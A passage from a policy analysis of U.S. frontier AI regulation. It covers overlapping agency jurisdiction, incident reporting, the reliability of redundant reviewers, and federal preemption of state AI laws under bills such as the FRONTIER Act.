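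State and federal involvement in this case depends largely on the patient's injury. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) makes the theft of model weights reportable only if it "results in death or bodily injury." Illinois uses the same words, and the Future of Privacy Forum describes actual harm as a general feature of the state definitions. If the attackers had copied the weights without hurting anyone, these laws would not have required the developer to report the theft to any of the three states. The FDA would have had nothing to review, and the SEC's rule doesn't apply to a company whose shares aren't publicly traded. In October, the White House told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately, but it attached no penalty for failing to do so.

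The theft of a frontier model's weights is among the most serious incidents a developer could face, because the thieves can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. Officials would want to know about a theft before anyone is hurt. The FRONTIER Act, a bill whose text is on Congresswoman Lori Trahan's website, would require a report within 72 hours whether or not anyone had been hurt. On this point it is much stronger than the state laws.

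The AI laws in the table also do not require the developer to warn customers such as the hospital, although a contract might. The hospital could therefore keep using the altered product even after six government offices had learned of the alteration.

### What goes wrong when powers overlap

The most visible result is duplicated work. In 2023, the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, run by 22 agencies. Electricity and water companies still complain about them. Participants in a recent Government Accountability Office panel said a single incident at a utility can require reports to several agencies with different deadlines and definitions (the consultancy Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*).

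In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco after a human driver hit her and threw her into its path. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the California Department of Motor Vehicles and the California Public Utilities Commission all held inquiries, which covered much the same few seconds of video. Cruise gave all three agencies incomplete accounts of the crash. It later paid penalties to NHTSA and the commission, plus a criminal fine for a false report.

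Agencies can also make conflicting demands. The SEC wants investors to learn of a serious breach within days, while criminal investigators often don't want the thieves to know it has been discovered. In April 2024, AT&T discovered that hackers had copied call and text records of nearly all its wireless customers. The Justice Department twice approved a delay in disclosure, and AT&T made the breach public in July. The SEC's rule already included an exception for such delays, and it seems to have worked.

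Executive Order 14409 directed CISA to help rural hospitals and local utilities get advanced AI tools. Ten days later, in June 2026, a Commerce Department export order led Anthropic to take two such models offline. Nobody had written an exception for this conflict.

Gaps are harder to see than duplication because no company complains about them. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The federal government traditionally regulates vehicles and leaves drivers to the states, a division that makes little sense when software is the driver. NHTSA invited developers to publish safety assessments but didn't evaluate them, and Arizona let companies test without submitting a safety plan. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that Arizona's weak oversight contributed to the crash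 and recommended that NHTSA require the assessments and evaluate them.

Similarly, the FDA and the Commerce Department might each reasonably suppose that the other had examined the hospital model. FDA reviewers examine the scan-reading product, but the software company can't show them how the developer trained or protected the model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would oversee the developer's safety framework, but only for catastrophic risks, which for deaths and injuries means more than 50 people in a single incident. A flaw that injured five patients in each of twenty hospitals would harm 100 people, but lawyers could dispute whether that was one incident or twenty.

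Agencies also waste time when two of them want the same work. The Justice Department and the FTC both enforce antitrust law, but by custom only one of them investigates a given company. In January 2024 the press reported that both wanted to investigate OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and that neither would yield. In June they agreed that the FTC would take OpenAI and Microsoft and the Justice Department would take the chipmaker Nvidia. Five months is a long time in this industry, although the FTC began a general study of AI partnerships in the meantime.

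### Overlap as insurance

Landau (1969), in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, argued that overlap can make public administration more reliable, because one agency can make up for another's failure. Political scientists used to treat such overlap as waste. Landau took the idea from engineering. An airliner with several engines is far more reliable than any one of its engines, provided that the failure of one doesn't damage the others. He argued that the Constitution already works this way, with its two legislative chambers and two levels of government.

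The Cruise case supports him. Officials at the California Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise showed them video only up to the car's first stop, and that they learned about the dragging from another government agency. The department then suspended Cruise's permits. If California had been the only regulator, it might have found out much later or not at all.

Banking offers better evidence. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, which comes close to an experiment because their ratings of the same bank can be compared. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and colleagues, 2014) found that federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners did. In states where the difference was larger, more banks failed. A bank inspected only by state examiners would have kept its good rating for longer.

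Gersen (2006), in *Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law*, offers another reason Congress might create overlap on purpose. Legislators often can't tell which agency will be more expert or energetic. If they give power to both, the agencies have to compete, which gives each a reason to build its expertise. Gersen also describes "underlap," where it is unclear whether any agency has authority. Both conditions exist in AI, where several agencies regulate a model's uses but none is clearly in charge of the model itself.

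A second agency is less help if it can't act. The Office of Thrift Supervision was the main supervisor of Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, and the FDIC was its insurer. The FDIC thought the bank was riskier than the supervisor did, but the supervisor limited FDIC examiners' access and resisted a lower rating until days before the bank failed in September 2008. The NSA would be in a similar position under the FRONTIER Act, because it could warn the Commerce Secretary of an imminent catastrophe but could not issue an emergency order.

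Marisam (2011) argues in *Duplicative Delegations* that agencies with duplicate powers usually avoid repeating each other's work, because budgets are limited and the White House discourages it. If so, overlapping powers create less waste than critics suppose, but they also make it less likely that one agency will catch what another misses. Two agencies may have legal authority over an AI model while only one is examining it.

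*A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) presents a mathematical model of a politician who can give a task to one agency or to several. If even one agency wants roughly what the politician wants, adding others is unnecessary and can do harm, because each may leave the effort to the rest. Extra agencies are useful when the agencies' goals differ from the politician's. This suggests that the case for a second AI regulator depends on how willing the first is to act. If Congress expects the Commerce Department to be reluctant to restrict a successful American product, it has good reason to give another agency the same power. If it trusts Commerce to act, a second agency might only make Commerce less careful.

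### The arithmetic of a second reviewer

The value of a second review depends heavily on whether the reviewers are independent. Suppose a careful reviewer has a 0.2 probability of missing a serious flaw in a model. If a second reviewer is equally good and their mistakes are independent, the probability that both miss the flaw is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

Reviewers who use the same tests tend to miss the same things. If each of two reviewers misses a flaw with probability p and their errors have correlation r, the chance that both miss it is p² + r × p × (1 − p). With p = 0.2 and r = 0.5, this is 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12. If the first reviewer misses the flaw, the second then has a 60 percent chance of missing it too, compared with 20 percent if their errors were independent.

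The reviewers may also become less careful because each counts on the other. If this raises each reviewer's chance of missing a flaw to 0.5, the chance that both miss it is 0.25 even when their errors are independent, which is worse than one careful reviewer would do alone.

| Review | Each reviewer's miss rate | Correlation | Flaws missed out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One careful reviewer | 0.2 | None | 20 |
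| Two careful, independent reviewers | 0.2 | 0 | 4 |
| Two careful reviewers with similar methods | 0.2 | 0.5 | 12 |
| Two reviewers who rely on each other | 0.5 | 0 | 25 |
| Two who rely on each other and use similar methods | 0.5 | 0.5 | 37.5 |

With independent errors, the pair stays better than one careful reviewer until each one's miss rate passes about 0.45. With a correlation of 0.5, the advantage disappears at about 0.31, so a fairly small loss of care is enough. (Nobody has measured these rates for people who test frontier models. The numbers illustrate the logic and shouldn't be taken as estimates.)

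These results complicate the usual advice that agencies should share methods and staff. Sharing makes each agency better, but it also makes their mistakes more alike. Suppose that CAISI and the NSA pooled their tests, and that this cut each agency's miss rate from 0.2 to 0.15 but raised the correlation between their misses from 0 to 0.5. The chance that both would miss the same problem would rise from 0.04 to about 0.09. At that correlation, each agency would have to cut its miss rate to about 0.07 to bring the chance of a joint miss back down to 0.04.

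Sharing access to the model, reports of past incidents and computing power helps two agencies without making them think alike. Sharing test questions and scoring rules is riskier, at least until each agency has written down its own conclusion. Sharing staff also carries a risk, because officials on loan bring their home agency's habits and blind spots along with useful skills. It would therefore be unwise for one agency to draw most of its testers from the other. Having each agency sign its own finding would help prevent a loss of care, because a missed flaw could then be traced to those who missed it.

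When one agency is much weaker than another, learning from the stronger one can be better than working independently. If one agency misses 60 of every 100 flaws and another, working independently, misses 20, there will be about 12 that neither finds. If the stronger agency trained the weaker one to miss only 20 as well, and their errors then had a correlation of 0.5, there would still be about 12. So if the weaker agency starts out missing more than 60, the training reduces the number of flaws that both miss, even though it gives them shared blind spots. Most sector regulators are probably in this position with frontier models today.

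Extra reviewers also raise more false alarms. If two agencies each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly objecting to a safe model, independently of each other, and either objection can delay the release, a safe model has a 19 percent chance of delay. This is a good reason to let a second agency require a public explanation or another review, rather than give it a full veto.

### How the remedies have performed

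With a single reporting portal, a company files one report, and the system passes it to every agency entitled to it, which avoids duplicate filings. This would be fairly easy for the four AI laws because they require such similar information. California, Illinois and New York all require the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether the model was in internal use (IRMI, an insurance publisher, reproduces the New York list). The FRONTIER Act requires nearly the same information.

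The record of such portals is mixed. Customs officials began building a common system for import and export filings in 2001 and finished its main functions in 2018. Traders now use it to meet the requirements of dozens of agencies, so the idea can work, but frontier developers can't wait 17 years. CISA launched an improved reporting form on November 9, 2026, but, as Mascellino notes, it didn't say in its announcement whether companies would use the form under the pending rule. The FRONTIER Act would have Commerce set up a separate mechanism. A shared portal would also be likely to attract hackers, since it would hold recent descriptions of many companies' weaknesses. In January 2024, hackers broke into a CISA system that held security information on chemical plants.

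A reporting portal can't fix differences in the definition of an incident. If three states don't count a theft of model weights as an incident when no one is injured, they won't receive reports of such thefts, even with a better form.

Mutual recognition goes further, because one agency accepts compliance with another's rule as compliance with its own. The 2022 statute behind CISA's rule already exempts a company from reporting to CISA if it has given another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar time and the two agencies have an agreement to share reports. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has promised that the final rule will fit with existing requirements (Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026)). Industry isn't yet convinced. CISA held town halls on the proposal in June (summarized in Covington's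 *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026)), and in October *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* still listed duplicate reporting among the points that companies might raise with the White House. Hospitals can't rely on an exemption yet, and Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026) suggests planning for CISA's deadline alongside HIPAA's.

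The state AI laws have a similar mechanism for federal rules. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. Developers can then choose to follow the federal text. New York's new office can also approve federal alternatives for incident reports, according to Davis Polk. The Senate-passed version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires the federal text to include independent audits, but a developer that follows that text satisfies the entire state act.

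The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour rule would easily meet California's standard. But the state might not learn about incidents, because the federal rule doesn't have to require a report to California. The bill partly solves this by letting state attorneys general sign up to receive the federal reports.

Recognition can also give federal guidance more force. In California and Illinois, a developer that chooses a designated federal document and then fails to follow it violates state law, even if the document isn't binding on its own. In principle, a state could designate the White House's voluntary testing framework if the framework covered incident reports. But the White House hasn't published the framework, and a state would have to read it before designating it.

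As introduced in February, a separate bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would shield developers from liability for some critical harms if they published safety protocols and reports. Developers could also meet this condition by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency. This recognition would save work, but Illinois would have no say if the EU or the federal government later relaxed its terms.

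Drug regulators have the most experience with recognition. In 1998 the United States and the European Union agreed to rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, but that part of the agreement never took full effect. They tried again in 2017. The FDA assessed each country's inspectors, and by July 2019 it had accepted all 28 member states. The lesson for AI is that an agency needs to check how another agency works before trusting its results, which can take years. Recognition also has a drawback under the arithmetic above, because the second inspection no longer takes place.

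A lead-agency rule, which settles in advance which agency acts first, is the natural remedy for disputes over jurisdiction. The antitrust agencies tried one in March 2002, when the Justice Department and the FTC divided industries between them so that they could stop arguing over individual cases. Senator Ernest Hollings, who chaired the subcommittee that controlled their budgets, objected, and the agencies abandoned the agreement in May. Only Congress could have kept it in force. The agencies went back to negotiating case by case, and were still doing so when OpenAI came up.

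In the hospital attack, a lead agency could at least make one official responsible for passing on warnings. The developer would report to Commerce, which would have a fixed number of hours to tell the FDA, CISA and the affected states. The July text of the FRONTIER Act gives state attorneys general a way to receive reports but contains no such requirement to notify the FDA or CISA.

Merging agencies is the most drastic remedy for overlap and has perhaps the worst record. Congress combined 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security in 2002. The Government Accountability Office added the department to its list of high-risk programs the next year, and some of the department's management problems were still on the list in 2025. Britain merged nine financial regulators into one around the turn of the century. It failed to prevent the collapse of the bank Northern Rock in 2007, and Parliament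 split the regulator up in 2013. Merging the bodies that test frontier models would end their disputes but leave nobody outside the merged agency to notice what it missed.

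## When federal standards override state law

The president can order federal agencies to stop duplicating each other's work but cannot order a state to do the same. A state law on AI stays in force until the state repeals it, a court strikes it down or a valid federal law displaces it. This displacement, called preemption, rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, under which federal law prevails over conflicting state law.

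### How preemption works

Congress can preempt state law expressly, by stating in a statute that states may not regulate a subject. Any lawsuit is then mostly about which state laws that wording covers.

Courts can also infer preemption from a statute that doesn't mention it. Under field preemption, a court concludes that federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that Congress left no room for the states. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that only the federal government may regulate the radiation safety of nuclear plants, but it let California keep a moratorium on new reactors because the state had justified the moratorium on economic grounds.

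Under conflict preemption, federal law overrides a state law if a company can't obey both, or if the state law would frustrate the federal law's purpose. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), an injured driver argued that Honda should have installed an airbag in her 1987 car. Federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint, so the Supreme Court rejected her claim.

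Federal inaction doesn't normally override state law. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that people injured by boat propellers could still sue under state law, even though the Coast Guard had considered requiring propeller guards and decided against it. The United States has no general statute on frontier AI, so developers who want to escape a state safety law have little federal law to support their case.

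An express preemption clause can set a floor, which lets states adopt stricter rules, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. Congress can also add a sunset date, on which the preemption ends unless Congress renews it.

Suppose Congress required large developers to commission one outside audit a year, and a state required one every six months. If each state audit also met the federal requirement, the number of audits a developer needed over four years would depend on the kind of preemption.

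| Federal statute | What happens to the state rule | Audits in four years |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | It stays in force | 8 |
| Ceiling | The state can't enforce it | 4 |
| Ceiling with a three-year sunset | The state can enforce it again in the fourth year | 5 |
| No clause, and a court finds that federal law fills the field | It falls when the court rules | 4, plus any extra ones before the ruling |
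| No clause, and a court looks for a conflict | It probably survives | 8 |

In the last case, the developer can obey both laws by commissioning two audits a year. To defeat the state requirement, it would have to show that Congress chose a yearly audit deliberately, perhaps to limit how often outsiders handle unreleased models. If the state also required developers to publish the full audit report and federal law forbade that, developers could not obey both, and federal law would override the publication requirement.

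### What the three state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). The laws place their heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They focus on catastrophic risks, which they define much as the FRONTIER Act does.

Developers must publish a safety framework and a report with each new model. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the report includes the model's release date, intended uses, restrictions on use, a summary of the risk assessment and the role outsiders played in that assessment. The laws differ more in how the state or anyone else would find out that a developer had failed to comply.

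| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used outside evaluators | Optional, with the same disclosure | Required |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, with an anonymous internal channel | None in the act | Yes, with an anonymous internal channel |
| Filing on ownership with a state agency | No | Yes | Yes |
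| Power to write detailed rules | Very limited | The financial services department has some | None stated |

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) points out that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies with California's law by publishing a minimal framework that describes its practices in general terms. California has no realistic way to demand more. New York could try to require more by rule, though Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator has the means, or perhaps the constitutional power, to closely supervise software companies in California.

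Illinois relies on auditors whom developers choose and pay. The statute calls for "generally accepted" auditing standards, which hardly exist yet for frontier models.

State legislators had considered much stronger measures. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS, found no such requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. Legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to California's SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote.

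SB 53 also contains a preemption clause, which stops California's cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. California, the state that companies complain about most, evidently saw some value in a single rule.

### The clauses in Congress

Five federal proposals from June to November 2026 deal with these laws in different ways.

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | State laws it would keep | Sunset |
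|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Those "specifically regulating" the development of any AI model | General laws, common-law claims, laws on deployment and use | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July | New duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents | General laws, laws on use by others, child protection, state purchasing | None in the clause |
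| Senate negotiators' draft, September | State AI laws, to an unknown extent | Not public | Not public |
| Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, November | Full text not yet public | Full text not yet public | Full text not yet public |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November | None that are stricter, according to a sponsor | Stricter state protections | Not applicable |

The June clause in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would bar states from enforcing existing laws on model development or passing new ones. It would apply to "any" AI model, including small ones that the draft's safety duties wouldn't cover. Both the clause and the draft's licensing system for outside verifiers would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

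The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists two more California laws that the sponsor's clause would override, beyond the three frontier laws. Some readers thought the clause covered only those three, which would have meant that a similar federal duty replaced each state one. The clause would also override all of AB 2013, which requires developers to post summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, which requires large AI services to mark generated images, audio and video. The draft offered voluntary NIST standards in place of SB 942's requirement.

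It is unclear exactly which state laws the draft would preempt. According to Bullock, no existing federal preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so judges would have no close precedent. Bullock thinks the draft's federal safety provisions are the best yet proposed, but that its preemption would make the draft as a whole do more harm than good. He would accept a one-for-one exchange of state rules for federal ones.

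The FRONTIER Act came closer to that exchange. Nat Purser, U.S. policy director of AVERI, which promotes audits of frontier AI, welcomed the bill's narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. According to the bill text on Congresswoman Lori Trahan's website, the preemption clause covers three subjects related to catastrophic risk: what developers disclose, how outsiders audit or certify them, and which incidents they report to governments. But the sunset is gone, so a state that lost its power over these subjects would get it back only if Congress passed another law.

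The clause would stop California from using SB 53 to make a developer publish its framework or report a safety incident to the state. The law's whistleblower protections would probably survive, since they concern what employees disclose. It is unclear whether California could still require a developer to *have* a framework and follow it, because that is not exactly disclosure. The ownership filings in New York and Illinois would probably survive.

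Oddly, the clause bars disclosure and approval requirements more clearly than it bars strict safety rules. A state could not require a developer to publish its tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons, or to get a certificate or other approval before release. But the clause's three subjects do not obviously cover a flat ban on releasing a model that gives such help. A developer would argue that a state ban frustrates the federal scheme, as in *Geier*, and might well win. The sponsors would do better to state in the bill whether states may impose such bans.

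The word "new" is also ambiguous. The clause forbids states to "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. If "new" means later than the federal act, SB 53 is unaffected, but if it means additional to the federal duties, much of SB 53 is preempted. The ban on enforcement and the sponsors' wish for uniform standards both support the second reading, though a state attorney general could reasonably argue for the first.

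The clause also protects more companies than the bill regulates. It covers anyone who builds or owns an AI model, including a laboratory that spends huge sums but has no revenue. The federal duty to publish a safety framework would not apply to such a laboratory, and no state could fill that gap. Current state laws wouldn't cover it either, because they have their own revenue tests, but for now states can amend those laws.

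The Senate draft may go furthest both in overriding state law and in strengthening federal safeguards. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, relays that it would override state AI laws, require developers to design products to prevent catastrophic risks, and let the government block the release of some unsafe models. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating it with Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. States would lose authority but get a stronger federal safeguard than any of them has enacted, although its exact strength was still under discussion in September.

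The SAFE AI Act would set minimum federal standards. Celeste Maloy, a Republican sponsor, told the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs that the bill leaves room for Utah and other states to write their own safeguards. Opinion on whether federal standards should override state law therefore does not split strictly along party lines.

### Separating development from use

Most of these proposals assume that the federal government can regulate how companies build AI while states regulate how people use it. The United States has tried a similar division with cars.

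Under a 1966 statute, once a federal safety standard covers some aspect of a car's performance, a state may not set a different standard for the same aspect. States license drivers, register cars, write traffic rules and decide who pays after a crash. This division of work works well as long as a person is driving the car.

Driverless cars made it harder to separate rules about a vehicle's design from rules about its use. California requires companies to get a permit before they run such cars on its roads, which is formally a rule about use. After a crash involving a Cruise car in October 2023, the state suspended the company's permits. The next month, Cruise recalled 950 cars under the federal system to change how their software behaves after a collision. The state used its power over roads, and the federal recall law covers vehicle defects, but both applied to the same software. The 1966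 vehicle safety statute did not stop California from acting, because no federal standard covered how that software drove.

Congress tried to settle the matter in 2017, when the House passed a bill that would have barred states from regulating the design, construction or performance of automated driving systems. The Senate never passed its own version, and states went on issuing permits. The precedent suggests that an unclear division between federal and state authority is tolerable while there are few federal standards. It is a weaker guide to what would happen after the federal government wrote detailed ones, because companies would then have much more reason to sue.

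The line between development and deployment is harder to draw for AI models. The June draft defines development as what a developer does before deployment, including training a model and judging whether it is safe to release. But a rule about a finished product often determines what has to happen in training. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a state law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would be fairly safe from preemption, while one that required changes to training or testing before release might not be.

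Suppose a state forbids companies to offer teenagers a chatbot that encourages self-harm. The June draft would leave that law in force because the law governs a product on sale. If the state instead required developers to test for this behavior before release, the draft would probably override the requirement, even though a careful company would run the same test to comply with the ban. The FRONTIER Act would leave both laws in force because it exempts laws that protect minors.

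Under the June draft, anyone who fine-tunes a model, which means training it further on their own data, becomes its developer. A hospital that fine-tuned a model on its patients' scans would therefore count as a developer, and a state law requiring hospitals to check such models for racial bias before using them might count as regulating development. The FRONTIER Act would not override that law, because racial bias in a model that reads scans is not a catastrophic risk as the bill defines it.

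Preempting state laws by subject, as the FRONTIER Act does, looks more workable than preempting them by the stage of a model's life cycle they regulate. A judge can usually tell whether a law is about disclosing catastrophic risks, but would find it much harder to say when a model's development ends, particularly if the developer updates it every few weeks.

### What the president can do without Congress

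The White House has wanted to stop state AI laws since 2025, but Congress has repeatedly declined to do so. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium that would have covered most state laws restricting AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. Its supporters had tried shortening it to five years. In December, congressional leaders also left preemption out of the annual defense bill.

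On December 11, 2025, Trump signed the order on state AI laws, which gave jobs to four parts of the government.

- The Justice Department was to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states, and did so in January 2026.
- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days, by March 11. It was also to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws.
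- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- The FTC was to issue a policy statement on how its law against deception applies to AI, including when that law displaces state rules that make models alter truthful answers.

The order can't displace a state law by itself. The Supremacy Clause gives the Constitution, federal laws and treaties priority over state law, and a president's instruction to his officials is none of these. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Supreme Court held that the enforcement preferences of federal officials don't preempt state law. A federal agency's rule can preempt state law, but only if Congress gave the agency power over the subject.

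Under a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause, the task force can argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce too heavily, even though Congress has passed no law on the subject. In 2023, however, the Supreme Court rejected such a challenge to a California pork law, although most of the farmers who would have to change their barns were in other states. A state law that treats local and out-of-state companies alike is now hard to defeat on this ground.

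The FCC has already lost a similar dispute. When it gave up most of its authority over broadband in 2017, it also tried to stop states from writing their own net neutrality rules. A federal appeals court held in 2019 that the commission couldn't preempt states across a field it had no power to regulate, and in 2022 another appeals court let California enforce its net neutrality law. The FCC has even less authority over AI developers, which are not phone or cable companies.

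An FTC policy statement is not legally binding. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to the FDA's opinion that its approval of a drug label displaced lawsuits under state law. A federal appeals court ruled in 2018 that Trump couldn't withhold grants from "sanctuary" cities without permission from Congress, so the Commerce Department would need to find that permission in the broadband statute before withholding broadband money. But a threat to funding can work without going to court, because a small state may decide that an AI bill isn't worth the risk.

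Private plaintiffs who relied on a federal statute have had more success. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law that required large online platforms to block deceptive election deepfakes. The judge found that it conflicted with Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post.

States kept legislating after the order. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later the same month, and Illinois followed in July. In November, Ziosi (2026) examined how California should implement SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, and expected the state's choices to influence AI governance well beyond its borders.

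In March 2026 the White House returned to Congress with legislative recommendations for a national standard. The standard would preempt state AI laws imposing "undue burdens" but leave the states some of their authority, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The June draft followed less than three months later. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) described it as reigniting the fight between the states and the administration, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that preemption had already brought Trahan significant criticism.

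### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption usually begin with the number of state bills. FREOPP, a free-market research group, counts 1,561 AI bills introduced in 45 states by March 2026, already more than in all of 2024. Londono argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), based on experience with other digital technologies, that a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing, so a federal law must preempt them. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors also want to avoid a patchwork, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

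Most bills never become law, though, and many have little to do with safety. The UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* finds that many of the bills in New York, New Jersey and California stall. It also finds that Texas, Maryland and Georgia passed the most AI laws over five years, 43 between them, and that California isn't in the top ten. But FREOPP counts 24 California laws in 2024 and 2025 alone, which would put the state near the top of the UC Davis ranking. The two must be counting different things, so neither total is a good measure of what companies have to do.

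The patchwork of state laws is still small for frontier developers. Bullock describes the transparency provisions of the three state laws as substantially identical, so one framework can largely satisfy all three. If a company with $500 million in revenue spent $5 million a year on compliance, which seems a high estimate, that would be one percent of its revenue. The complaint about a patchwork is stronger for laws like AB 2013, which has no size threshold and applies to startups and open-source projects with no compliance staff. It will also become stronger if more states copy the Illinois audit and each requires its own version.

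The constitutional argument for overriding state law is that large states end up governing everyone. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue that Congress should govern the national AI market and states should police harmful uses within their borders. They write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Adam Thierer told Congress at the hearing “AI at a Crossroads” that California and New York shouldn't dictate AI policy for the whole nation.

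A developer can't easily train one model for California and another for Texas, so a California rule about training would also affect Texans, who never voted for it. The Supreme Court's ruling in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* makes this a weak argument against the rule in court, but Congress can still act on it. The argument is weaker against a disclosure law, because when California makes a company publish its safety framework, people in Texas can read it too, and nobody has to build a different model.

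Thierer also warns that a confusing set of local rules would hurt the United States in its competition with China. So far, little that has happened in 2026 supports this. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June while SB 53 was in force, and it was the federal Commerce Department that got them taken offline three days later. SB 1047 might have slowed a release, but California's governor vetoed it.

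The best argument for a national rule is probably the federal government's capacity. Bullock observes that the Commerce Department can write detailed regulations, license auditors and set a minimum quality for safety frameworks, and that no state can match the federal government's experience or resources. He also thinks the federal government should start building this expertise now, because it can't do so in a few days once a crisis has begun. These are reasons to pass a federal law, but a law that let states set stricter rules would build the same expertise as one that stopped them from doing so. The case for including preemption is mostly political. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept it, and many Republicans might not vote for new federal duties without it.

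### The case for state authority

Defenders of state laws point out that the federal bills grew out of them. CSIS calls the states test beds because Congress can now see that the strictest proposals failed and more moderate ones passed. Some of the June draft's transparency provisions copy SB 53 almost word for word. Without California's law, the sponsors would have had to start from scratch or from the companies' own voluntary policies.

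The state laws are limited as experiments, however. The same few companies are subject to all three, so nobody can compare a regulated group with an unregulated one. Legislators have mostly learned which bills can pass, and they know much less about which ones prevent harm. The Illinois audits may prove the most informative difference among the laws, if officials look at what the auditors find.

States have also acted much faster than Congress. California enacted its law in September 2025, and Congress still had not passed one by December 2026. Acting quickly had a drawback, as xAI's thin framework shows, but even a framework like that gives the public more than it had before.

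The most serious worry about preemption is that federal law could remove state protections before replacing them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises this objection to a federal plan that relied on test methods and certified assessors that don't exist yet. Preemption can take effect at once, while the methods and assessors may take years to develop.

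The FRONTIER Act could leave a gap between state and federal requirements. Its preemption clause has no starting date of its own, so it would ordinarily apply from the day the bill became law. Companies that were already large developers would have another year to publish a federal framework and arrange the first audit. If the president signed the bill on July 1, 2027, California might lose its power to require published frameworks that day, but the federal duty would not begin until July 1, 2028. Most developers would probably leave their existing frameworks online, but a developer could weaken its framework or take it down while Commerce was deciding what the minimum should be.

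A sunset on preemption is one response to the fear that the federal government will do nothing. Trahan's office defended the June draft's three-year limit as a way to keep Congress engaged. But a fixed limit would end preemption even if the federal system was working well, and would keep it in place for three years even if Commerce never finished a rule.

It would work better for Congress to let each state duty continue until its federal replacement took effect. California's framework requirement, for example, would lapse only when the federal one began. Congress could also let states resume enforcement if Commerce stopped carrying out the law. Developers would have less certainty about dates, but they would have a strong reason to want the federal rules finished on time.

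## How states help enforce and supplement federal standards

Congress can stop states from writing their own rules on a subject and still let them enforce the federal ones. The FRONTIER Act would do both. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes the bill's preemption clause as aimed at the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. The bill would also let state attorneys general sue developers who break the new federal duties, so a state could act when the U.S. Justice Department chose not to.

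Congress has let states enforce federal standards before. A 1998 law lets state attorneys general enforce federal rules on children's online privacy, and since 2009 they have been able to enforce HIPAA, the health privacy law. In 2019 the FTC and New York's attorney general obtained $170 million from Google over YouTube's tracking of children, and New York received $34 million of it.

### Opting in

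Under the July text of the bill, on Congresswoman Lori Trahan's website, a state attorney general would have to opt in to receive reports and opt in separately to sue.

- Under section 4, the state receives reports of critical safety incidents, along with the summaries that large developers must send every three months on catastrophic risks from their own internal use of models. It can then sue over frameworks, yearly audits, model reports and incident reports.
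- Under section 5, the state receives the licensed verifiers' reports on the very large developers, and any violations that the verifiers refer. It can then sue over those developers' duties to hire, admit and answer a verifier.

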